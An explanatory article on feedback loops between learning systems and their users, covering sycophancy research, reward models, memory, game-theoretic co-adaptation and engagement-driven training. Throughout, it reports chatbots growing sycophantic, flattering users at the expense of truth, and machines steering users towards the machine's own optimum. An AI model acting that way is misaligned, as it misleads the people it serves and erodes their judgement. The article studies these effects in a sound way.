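# Virtuous and vicious feedback loops between learning systems and their users

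## Feedback loops between a learning system and its users

A feedback loop forms when a system learns from its users and also changes their behaviour, which then shapes what the system learns next. Shopping and film recommenders, navigation apps, coding assistants and chatbots can all form such loops with their users. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in recommendation services, where the recommender trains on users' choices and influences what they choose next, and those new choices enter the next round of training.

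For example, a man asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel with his brother. The first reply presents both sides. He objects, the chatbot gives way, and he thanks it. The next evening he tells the story with more confidence, and the chatbot, which now keeps a note that he values support, agrees sooner. After two months he expects agreement, so when a reply raises his brother's view, he takes it for a fault and presses the thumbs-down button. The chatbot has gradually become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of truth or their interests. The man has changed too, and neither he nor the chatbot's designers intended the result.

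### The parts of the loop

The loop has four parts. The first is the system's behaviour, such as a reply or a ranked list of videos. The second is the user. The system's behaviour affects his beliefs (who was to blame), his preferences (what he wants from a reply) and his habits (how often he asks, how closely he reads). The third is user feedback, which can be explicit, such as a rating, or implicit, such as a click, a follow-up message or a return the next day. The fourth is the update, which uses this feedback to change the system's behaviour.

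If any part of a feedback loop is missing, there is influence or learning but no loop. In a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated the user's part. They assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group without one. They wiped the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbots learned nothing. The users still changed. People with the agreeable version felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks, and the rise was steeper than among people with the neutral one. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% picked the agreeable one to continue with. A company that measured success by continued use would have received that preference as a signal.

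User ratings can also make a learning system less candid. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of one assistant by changing only its written instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9% on a test of truthfulness, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet people who talked with the accurate version rated it less satisfying and less respectful than people who talked with any other version rated theirs. The two sycophantic versions were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary one, so training on these ratings would discourage candor without clearly rewarding extra flattery. The version people talked to did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions, so ratings can be skewed even when the effect on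 users' beliefs is too small to detect.

### How a system learns from people

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) write a language model's policy as π(y | x), the probability of giving reply y when the conversation so far is x. The model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, determine these probabilities, and training changes the weights.

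Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a number called the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weight matters as much as their content. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals for an April 2025 update, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic.

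People cannot rate every response that training produces, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give each reply a score r that accounts for their picks. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%; if A's score is 2 points higher, it is about 88%. The score then serves as the reward. It depends on which replies raters choose, not why, so a reply that wins because it is right gets the same score as one that wins as often because it is pleasant.

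Recommenders usually learn from clicks, purchases or viewing time. The system uses past choices to estimate how likely a person is to pick each item, shows the items with the highest estimates, and adds the outcome to its data. People can only click on what they see, so the system's recommendations partly determine the data it later learns from.

A conversation holds richer signals than a click. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes or a no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method runs the model again with the complaint in view and compares, for each word of the original reply, the new probability with the old:

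score of a word = log(probability with the complaint in view) − log(probability without it)

Words that look worse in hindsight get a negative score, and training makes them rarer. Using about 14,000 logged conversations, Kleine Buening and colleagues raised one open model's win rate on a standard test of helpfulness from 49.3% to 51.9%, with no loss on the other tests they ran for that model. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the hidden reward of the user in the conversation. This is desirable while the user wants accurate, usable answers, but if the user has come to prefer agreement, the update makes the model more agreeable.

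### Three routes of adaptation

A system can adjust to its users by three routes, which differ greatly in speed and reach.

The fastest feedback loop runs within a single conversation. Each reply depends on everything said so far, so a model can change its tone or give up a position in seconds without any change to its weights. Starting a new conversation removes the effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 3,298 test messages, each containing a claim that a good reply should not simply endorse. Across 14 models, a long preceding conversation that revealed a person's character and circumstances raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points. An equally long preceding conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by about 1.5 points, so the personal content seems to matter more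 than the length.

Stored memory acts over days or months, because many assistants keep a profile of the user and place it before later conversations. In the same experiments, a one-paragraph profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. It rose in all 14 models, but the size of the increase varied widely, with 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile added less when a long conversation separated it from the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented people and wrote every context in advance, so their figures measure how strongly a model reacts to a profile, but not how a profile and its user develop together.

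In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students bring their everyday questions to a study chatbot for two weeks, about 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without context from these histories. For three models, the largest increases in over-agreeable advice came with memory profiles distilled from the histories (45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini). GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when given the raw conversations but not the profile. It also became more agreeable when given synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the rise in some models has little to do with learning about the user.

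Summarising earlier chats may itself make a model more sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that reread the earlier chats, and that the step that extracts memories from the chats accounted for much of the difference. A plausible explanation is that a summary keeps the user's opinions but drops the doubts around them. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

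When a chatbot has memory, its user increasingly deals with something he helped to make. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a person at interaction 500 is responding to a meaningfully different chatbot than at interaction 10. Their proposal is theoretical, and the differences between models in the experiments above suggest that it holds far more for some chatbots than for others.

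Retraining changes the model's weights, so it changes the system for everyone who uses it. Anthropic asks consumer users of its chatbot Claude for permission to train on their chats, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gives better models "for all users" as a reason to agree. Anything bad the model learns from some users also reaches the others. Retraining has usually been the slowest route, with months between versions, but it can be much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model Composer into rewards, recalculates all the weights, tests the result and releases it as often as every five hours.

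The route also determines who can undo a change. A user can open a new conversation and often delete a stored memory, but only the developer can reverse a retraining.

### Three distinctions

Discussions of these loops use several pairs of opposites that sound alike and mean different things.

*Reinforcing* and *balancing* describe the structure of a loop. A reinforcing loop enlarges a deviation each time round, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound keeps getting louder. A balancing loop shrinks the deviation, as a thermostat does. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, without implying that either is good or bad. Pedreschi and colleagues recount a simulation of predictive policing that shows how little may separate the two. Software sends officers to the district with the most predicted crime, the officers record the crimes they find there, and the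 records raise the next prediction, until the simulated pattern no longer resembles the historical one. The simulation's makers proposed adding a balancing influence to the same loop, through a correction that makes a district less likely to receive officers as the crimes discovered there enter the data.

A reinforcing loop is *virtuous* if its result is good and *vicious* if its result is bad, so using either word requires stating the standard for judging the result. The man with the chatbot is in a virtuous loop if the standard is his satisfaction each evening, but in a vicious one if the standard is how well he understands his brother. Balancing loops can also be harmful, because they resist change and can therefore keep a bad state in place.

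*Positive and negative reinforcement* are terms from the psychology of learning for how one party acquires a behaviour. Reinforcement is any consequence that makes a behaviour more likely in future, and punishment is any consequence that makes it less likely. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* explains that "positive" means the consequence adds something and "negative" means it takes something away. In negative reinforcement, the learner repeats an action because it removes something unpleasant. Heidenreich and Pedersen (2026), in *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare*, give the example of an animal that keeps charging at a caregiver because charging gains it distance from a person it fears. A chatbot user who returns because reassurance relieved a worry has learned in the same way. Each example describes one step of learning in one party, and whether the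 loop containing that step is reinforcing or balancing depends on what the other party does next.

### A two-variable model

A small calculation shows when mutual influence dies away and when it runs off. Let s be the system's excess agreeableness, with zero for a system that agrees exactly when it should. Let u be the user's excess demand for agreement. Writing s′ and u′ for the values one round later:

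s′ = 0.8s + bu

u′ = 0.8u + bs

The 0.8 means that either excess, left alone, shrinks by a fifth each round, because other experience pulls the user back and other training does the same to the system. The coupling, b, is how strongly each side pushes the other. All the values are illustrative, not measured.

Adding the two equations gives s′ + u′ = (0.8 + b)(s + u). The total excess is multiplied by 0.8 + b every round, so everything depends on whether that factor lies above or below 1. Starting from s = u = 1:

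| Coupling b | Growth factor per round | s and u after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.59 |

At b = 0.1 the two sides reinforce each other, and the excess after ten rounds is three times what it would have been without coupling. It still fades, because the pull back to normal is stronger than the reinforcement. Above b = 0.2, each side gains more from the other than the fifth it loses each round, so the excess grows without any further cause.

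Subtracting the equations gives s′ − u′ = (0.8 − b)(s − u), so the gap between the two sides closes quickly. When only the system starts out too agreeable, with s = 1, u = 0 and b = 0.3, both sides are at about 1.3 after ten rounds. They would reach the same level if the user had started it instead, so an observer at that point cannot tell from their state which side began.

The two couplings need not be equal. If the user influences the system with strength b and the system influences the user with strength c, the long-run growth factor is 0.8 + √(bc). A system that follows its user closely (b = 0.4) but hardly affects them (c = 0.05) gives a factor of about 0.94, and the excess dies out. If the same total influence is split equally, 0.225 each way, the factor is 1.025 and the excess grows. Experiments on only one direction of influence therefore cannot settle whether a loop will run away.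 The effect of a memory profile is evidence about b, and the effect of three weeks with an agreeable chatbot is evidence about c, but the outcome depends on their product and on how fast each side recovers.

Above the threshold, growth in the model never stops. In a real pair it must, because an assistant can at most agree with its user every time. More elaborate models are nonlinear and include randomness. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents one for a user and a sycophantic chatbot. It also has a critical threshold, beyond which the chatbot's replies amplify the user's initial view and the user's opinion can settle into either of two states, one of them delusional.

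Reversing one sign turns the loop into a balancing one. If the user grows wary when the assistant agrees too readily, the user's equation becomes u′ = 0.8u − bs. With b still at 0.3 and a start of s = u = 1, the assistant's excess first rises to 1.1, then falls to slightly below zero by the seventh round and about −0.28 after ten. The pair has overshot into mild contrariness on its way back to normal, and the swings get smaller. With b above 0.6 they would get larger, because each side would overcorrect the other.

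The same equations can describe a virtuous loop. Let s be the system's accuracy above its usual level and u the user's care in correcting it, also above the usual. Careful corrections make the system more accurate, and visible improvement makes correcting it seem worthwhile. With b = 0.3, both grow by a tenth each round, and the loop is virtuous by the standard of accuracy. With b = 0.1, early gains fade just as the early harm did. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "virtuous cycle" for a related design, in which a model gathers experience in use, trains on it and returns to gather better experience. Cursor's figures suggest that learning from users can improve a system in practice. In a comparison on live users, the retrained Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues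 give no figures on whether users became more careful. If people check a more accurate system less, the coupling from accuracy to care is negative and the loop is a balancing one, in which gains in accuracy reduce the corrections that produced them.

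## What happens when a person and a machine adapt to each other

In the two-variable model, each side reacted to the other by a fixed rule. Real users and learning systems also have goals, and each changes its behaviour to meet its goal better. When both do this during the same interaction, they co-adapt. A powered leg brace, for example, may adjust its push to save its wearer energy while the wearer adjusts his stride to the push.

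Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can predict where co-adaptation settles. It treats the person and the machine as two players. Each player acts to lower a number called its cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed and depends on both players' actions.

### The possible outcomes

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, used a game small enough to solve by hand. The person chooses a number h and the machine chooses a number m. Their costs are:

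person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is lowest when h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest when h and m are both 0. Each minimum is zero. Each player controls only one of the two numbers, so neither can reach its own optimum alone.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions from which neither player can lower its cost by changing only its own action. For a fixed m, the person's cost is lowest where its slope in h is zero, at h = m/3 − 2/15. For a fixed h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, where the person's cost is 0.144 and the machine's is 0.020.

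In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player leads, choosing its action with the other's response in mind, and the other follows. Suppose the person leads. The machine will answer any h with m = h, so the person can replace m by h in the first formula:

person's cost when the machine follows = (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125

When the machine adapts to h, the person's cost is lowest at h = 0.2, where it is 0.080, little more than half its value at the Nash equilibrium. The machine's cost is again 0.020. The person gains by forgoing a short-term improvement. If m stayed at 0.2, moving h down to about −0.07 would lower the person's cost, but m would follow and the gain would disappear.

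The machine can also lead with a policy instead of a single action. It commits to a rule for responding to every possible human action h, and chooses the rule so that the person's best reply is the action best for the machine. Game theorists call the result a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, and in this game it coincides with the machine's own optimum.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
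|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side has a correct model of the other's responses | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### The cursor experiments

Chasnov and colleagues recruited 60 people online, 20 for each of three experiments. Each participant moved a cursor left or right, and its position set h. The height of a black bar on the screen showed the participant's current cost, and participants were told to keep the bar as small as possible. The screen did not show the machine's action. The machine had its own cost function and a record of the cursor's position, but no information about the person's cost.

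In the first experiment the machine adjusted only its action, 60 times a second, by moving m a fraction α of the way towards h. The researchers tried seven values of α. At α = 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and at α = 1 it copied the cursor at once. People ended up close to the Nash equilibrium with the slowest machine, but did better with the fastest, ending up close to the Stackelberg equilibrium with themselves as leaders.

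The machine's speed matters because people learn by nudging the cursor and watching the bar. If the machine is slow, a nudge changes h while m hardly moves, so the bar shows the effect of h alone. The person takes the quick improvement, the machine slowly adjusts, and the two end at −0.2. If the machine is fast, every nudge changes both numbers, and the bar shows the effect of the person's choice after the machine has adjusted to it. People could therefore lead the machine without knowing that it was adapting to them. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift by simulating a person who learns this way, more slowly than the machine adapts. By the same reasoning, a user should find it easier to learn to steer a chatbot that adapts within a conversation than one that changes at the next retraining.

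A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with two-dimensional actions and again found that machines that adapted faster moved people from Nash towards Stackelberg. They then gave 30 other people a small heat map of the costs around the cursor, which moved the outcomes back towards Nash. The map was accurate only while the machine stayed still, so it pointed people towards the quick improvement.

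In the second experiment of Chasnov and colleagues, the machine built a model of the person's responses. In each pair of trials, it followed the same rule twice, but in one trial it added a small constant to its action. It then estimated how the person responds by dividing the change in the person's position by the change in its own action. At the start, the theoretical value is −0.2, meaning that the person lowers h by 0.2 when m rises by 1. Before the next pair of trials, the machine switched to the rule that was best against a person with the estimated response.

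This raised the machine's cost and lowered the person's. The cost functions show why. The first update changes the machine's rule from m = h to m = 1.17h. If the person kept responding along the old line, the machine's cost would fall slightly, from 0.0200 to 0.0195. But that line was the person's best reply to the old rule, and once the person adjusts to the new one, the machine's cost rises to 0.031. Repeating the process leads to the third row of the table, where each side's model of the other is correct and the machine's cost is about twice what it was at the start. By the last round, people's responses had the slope the theory predicts, though their average position stopped a little short of the predicted point.

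In the third experiment the machine adjusted its whole policy by its results. It followed the rule m = Lh, tried two slightly different values of L in a pair of trials, compared its own costs, and moved L in the cheaper direction. Under this rule the person's cost becomes:

(½ − L/3 + 7L²/30)h² + (2/15 − 22L/75)h + 12/125

At the starting value, L = 1, the middle term is negative for positive h, so moving right lowers the bar until h reaches 0.2. At L = 5/11, the middle term disappears and the bar is lowest at h = 0, where the machine's cost is also lowest. Calculating 5/11 would have required the person's cost function. The machine instead moved towards that value by trial and error over ten rounds, and by the end its cost was not significantly different from zero.

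In every round, people still found roughly the best position that the machine's rule allowed, and the machine could steer them because they were good at this. The damage was limited in this game, where the person's predicted cost rose from 0.080 to 0.096, which is worse than leading but still much better than the Nash equilibrium.

These results come from a very simple setting. People controlled one number for 10 to 14 minutes, pursued a goal the experimenters prescribed, and were paid two dollars regardless of how tall the bar stayed. However, Chasnov and colleagues found the same pattern with cost functions of a different shape and, in the third experiment, also with another starting rule and nine different locations for the machine's optimum. There is also some evidence from physical tasks. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot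 helped 20 people with a wrist-tracking task while estimating their costs, and the pairs settled into stable states that resembled Nash equilibria. For a typical participant, the estimate levelled off in about 20 seconds.

The cursor game's prescribed costs are the more serious limitation, because real users have to find out what they want, and what they want can change. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* lets the person's reward function change as they discover what the robot can do. The cursor game doesn't include such changes, or systems that benefit from changing what their users want.

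### Agreement and anticipation

A machine's skill at steering a person can threaten or serve that person, depending on how far their cost functions agree. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), Isa, Ratliff and Burden gave both players the same cost function but hid it from the machine. Their machine probed people much as the machine in the third experiment did. It first held its action still and recorded where the person went. Then it tied its action to the cursor, so that the person in effect controlled both actions, and recorded where the person moved them. In the one-dimensional version, their equations imply that the machine's remaining error halves every round after the first. The machine's estimates consistently approached the shared optimum in tests with 80 people on that version and 20 on each of three larger ones.

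When the costs conflict, the result depends on which side anticipates the other's learning. In the second experiment, the machine accurately modeled how people responded to its actions but not how they would respond to a change of policy, and it lost. In the third experiment, the machine measured its costs after people had adapted to each policy, and it won.

A participant could have stopped this by keeping the cursor at 0.2 whatever the bar did. The machine's best answer to a fixed h is m = h, so its trials would have shown that L = 1 gave it the lowest cost, and the person's cost would have stayed at 0.080. This takes some patience, because the participant could have made the bar smaller by moving the cursor during the machine's trials with other values of L. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) contains a general result of this kind for learners with "no swap regret", which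 means that in the long run they could not have done noticeably better by consistently replacing one of their actions with another. Against such a learner, the best long-run reply is to play the Stackelberg leader's strategy in every round, so an algorithm can be led even if it is a competent learner.

A person and a machine that adapt to each other may never settle into a stable pattern. *Deep mechanism design*, which considers AI systems that design social and economic rules, warns that if the designer and the people under the rules adapt at similar speeds, the rules always fit past behaviour and learning can become unstable. It compares them to two pedestrians who collide because each steps aside in the same direction. One remedy is to change the rules more slowly than people adapt to them.

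### Users who train the algorithm

Many people already try to influence what algorithms learn about them. Someone who enjoys a silly song may skip it to avoid being recommended more like it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) defines such behaviour by comparison with a naive user, who responds to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable now. A strategic user chooses responses for their total value over time, including their effect on later recommendations. If there is only one interaction, the two behave identically.

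An experiment with 750 people, using a music player the researchers had built, tested whether users change their behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from it. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half knew only that the researchers were studying people's tastes. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. The description did not affect which songs were played, so the difference came from people's beliefs about the algorithm. Expecting recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure, which suggests that participants were not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

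Nearly half the participants reported using similar tactics on their usual platforms, such as private browsing or separate accounts for different moods. In a survey in *Can Users Fix Algorithms* (2025), 32 of 100 respondents said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people see. A designer therefore cannot tell from the data whether a like expresses enjoyment or is meant as an instruction to the algorithm. If the algorithm changes, the same people may respond differently to the same songs.

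These studies show that users try to steer the algorithm, but they don't show that users succeed. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when users can succeed in a Stackelberg game where they are the leaders. The algorithm maximises the time users spend. Users decide deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. One kind of item is tempting and the other is more rewarding, and some users would be better off with the rewarding kind even though the tempting kind holds them longer.

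Suppose a man wants calm music while he works but is easily distracted by his favourite singer. When he accepts what the algorithm plays, he listens to the singer for 30 minutes and to calm music for 10. If he always accepts, the algorithm gets more listening time by playing the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, he must accept the singer less than one time in three, which brings the singer's average below 10 minutes.

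Whether this is worth it depends first on the other users, because they shape the algorithm's initial guess about him. The algorithm will start with calm music if the share of users like him, multiplied by the time they spend on calm music, is at least as large as the pull of everyone else towards the singer. He must then be willing to refuse the singer often enough, but he will rarely have to do it.

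If there are too few users like him, the algorithm starts with the singer and he has to pay for a better selection by refusing. Let a session with the singer be worth 8 to him and one with calm music 10, and let γ be the weight he gives to the next session relative to the current one. Accepting the singer every time is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting calm music from then on is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 8/10. In Shirali's general form, the user's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must exceed

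(value of the better item) / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

That is 5 sessions here. If the singer were worth 9.5, it would be 20 sessions, so steering takes the most foresight when the better item is only slightly better. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm in effect leads him, even though he formally moves first.

A small design change can lower the threshold. Suppose the man can signal disinterest by pressing a button, which takes 0.5 in effort. The button has to take some effort, but not much. He can then listen to the singer some of the time and press the button, instead of refusing the singer outright. In the example, this lowers the required horizon from 5 sessions to about 3.9. If the singer kept him listening for only 12 minutes instead of 30, the horizon would fall to about 1.9, because he could accept the singer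 more often and still make calm music the better choice for the algorithm.

Shirali applies the same reasoning to a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies keep people talking but delay their progress. A user who looks far enough ahead could steer the chatbot by ending conversations when it merely affirms. Shirali's model is purely theoretical and assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has correctly inferred their strategies. The first assumption is doubtful for someone in therapy, who may feel better after an affirming conversation and have no way of knowing how much a more challenging one would have helped.

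## How use can improve both the system and its users

When a person and a machine work toward the same result, adapting to each other can benefit both. For example, if a new version of a coding assistant makes fewer mistakes, programmers might use it more and give it harder work. They might also keep more of its code, correct the rest, and learn with practice to make more precise requests and corrections. Training on these responses could then improve the next version, which programmers would use still more. This virtuous loop can break at any step. More use does not always lead to more careful responses, and training on careful responses can still teach the system the wrong lesson.

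### A game that learned from its players

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, built such a loop around a free online role-playing game. In each mini-game, a player and a language model played characters in a medieval fantasy world and exchanged six lines each. The researchers judged their models by the continue rate, the share of mini-games after which players chose to play another. To encourage good writing, the game automatically scored each of the player's lines and ranked players on a leaderboard.

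The models picked their replies from a fixed list, so the researchers could screen the list for offensive language in advance. In training, a model saw a conversation up to a player's line and learned to pick that line as the reply. Shuster and colleagues reasoned that an engaged player writes a sensible reply even after the model has made a mistake. Models trained on players' lines found the player's actual reply among 20 candidates 86.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for models trained on the models' own lines.

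The first models learned only from conversations between paid crowdworkers. Shuster and colleagues then retrained twice, each time adding conversations from the game:

| Round | Training examples from the game | Accuracy on game conversations | Accuracy on crowdworkers' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81.6% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 50,982 | 84.6% | 87.7% |
| 3 | 230,992 | 87.6% | 87.7% |

Most of the gain was specific to the game, as the models adapted to the way its players talk. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers did and "smiles" 12.9 times as often, and they talked less about farming.

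The effect on players' behaviour was smaller. The game assigned a model to each mini-game at random, and in the second round continue rates ranged from 68% to 75%. Training on game conversations raised the rate by 1.3 points, give or take 0.7. If a player continues with probability p after every mini-game, the expected number of mini-games is 1/(1 − p), so raising p from 72% to 73.3% yields about 5% more conversation per player. The second round supplied three and a half times as many new examples as the first, so most of that growth must have had other causes, such as advertising or a longer collection period. Offering players three ways to continue instead of one raised the continue rate by 3.3 points with the same model, which is more than the new data did.

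The loop was still worth running because the data was cheap. Shuster and colleagues paid only for advertising, which cost a fifth as much per utterance as crowdsourcing. Each example from players also improved the models more, so reaching the same accuracy on game conversations with crowdworkers' data cost over eight times as much. By the end, 13,188 people had played. Shuster and colleagues also expected better models to lead players to write better, but they did not test this, so their evidence for improvement is mostly about the system.

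### Loops in current products

Today's loops can be much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

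The difficulty for such a model is knowing when to suggest nothing, because unwanted suggestions are distracting. In a simplified form of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is lower. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted less often.

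Cursor updates so often because its training method needs examples of what the current version does. Data from an older version shows how users responded to choices that the current one may no longer make. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from fresh data in a very different Meta product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained two copies of one model, one with prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy with recent prompts had a 10.6% advantage in engagement depth, which measures how much people chat if they chat at all, and a 1.6% advantage in breadth, which measures how regularly they chat.

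Meta's loop ran through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Each time, Meta collected new conversations, updated its reward models with paid annotators' choices, and trained the next version. In week-long randomised comparisons, seven of the eight public versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth.

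### Half a loop

Many studies of learning from users cover only the half of the feedback loop in which the system learns. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 26.5% of users' messages ask again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail, while only 1.25% express praise. Their method has a model rewrite the reply that prompted the feedback and then trains it to prefer the rewrite. In a small human study, the trained model's replies beat the original model's 72.6% of the time. But they never released the new model to the people whose messages it was trained on, so nobody knows how those people would have responded. The hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues also learned from WildChat, whose replies came from other companies' models.

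In the opposite half of the loop, people learn from a system that does not learn from them, as when a chess player improves by playing against a fixed program. Working with an accurate AI can likewise improve people's own judgement. These gains may be large, but they do not compound, because the program does not improve along with the player. A half loop also cannot correct itself. If training makes a chatbot ask too many questions, users will show their annoyance only after they use the new version.

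### Users who can judge the result

The most basic condition for a full loop to be virtuous is that users can tell good output from bad. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this with small language models that worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In one setting, the models had to find and buy products in an online shop. When the judge knew the true outcome, the models improved from 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week and kept their gains. When each model judged its own work, the average score was 55 after one week but only 27 after two.

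In another setting, the model was a customer-service agent that changed bookings and orders in a database the customers could not see. A separate program read each customer's closing message and accepted the conversation for training if the customer was clearly satisfied. The program read the messages correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer, for instance, warmly thanked an agent that had not carried out the requested flight cancellations. In 30 days, the share of test tasks solved by the larger of the two models tested fell from 23% to 4%.

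The damage also depends on how good the system already is. Before training, the program detected satisfaction after 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. At these rates, failures would make up 11% of the accepted conversations for an agent that succeeds half the time. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, they would make up 70%, because there are many more failures to misread. The same signal from the same users can therefore sustain a virtuous loop in a strong system and a vicious one in a weak system. If training on misread failures lowers the success rate, failures will make up an even larger share of the next day's training data.

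### Signals that reflect their judgement

A user may know that a reply is bad even when the training signal doesn't show it. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several signals in 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, and users' responses to them. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it. They then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and chose the one most likely to produce the signal, according to the classifier. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and a language model checked them for unwanted qualities.

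| Signal used to choose replies | Comparisons won minus lost (percentage points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User writes back at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes a joyful message of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that keep the user writing made the chatbot more provocative without making its replies better. Choosing replies that users respond to with joy improved them and halved the share of controversial ones, though Pang and colleagues note that avoiding controversy may also discourage serious discussion. Choosing replies that draw a long message from the user produced the ones crowdworkers liked best, but also more unfriendly ones, perhaps because angry users write long messages too. All three signals come from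 the same conversations, and all seem plausible in advance.

Politeness is another source of error. In Kongsilp's shop, the simulated users knew whether a purchase was right, but some thanked the assistant for trying and left when it failed. An early version of the program that read their reactions counted these thanks as success. After learning from one to three of these mislabeled failures on the first night, three of five models almost stopped buying anything and never recovered. A later version of the program first checked whether a message judged the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version.

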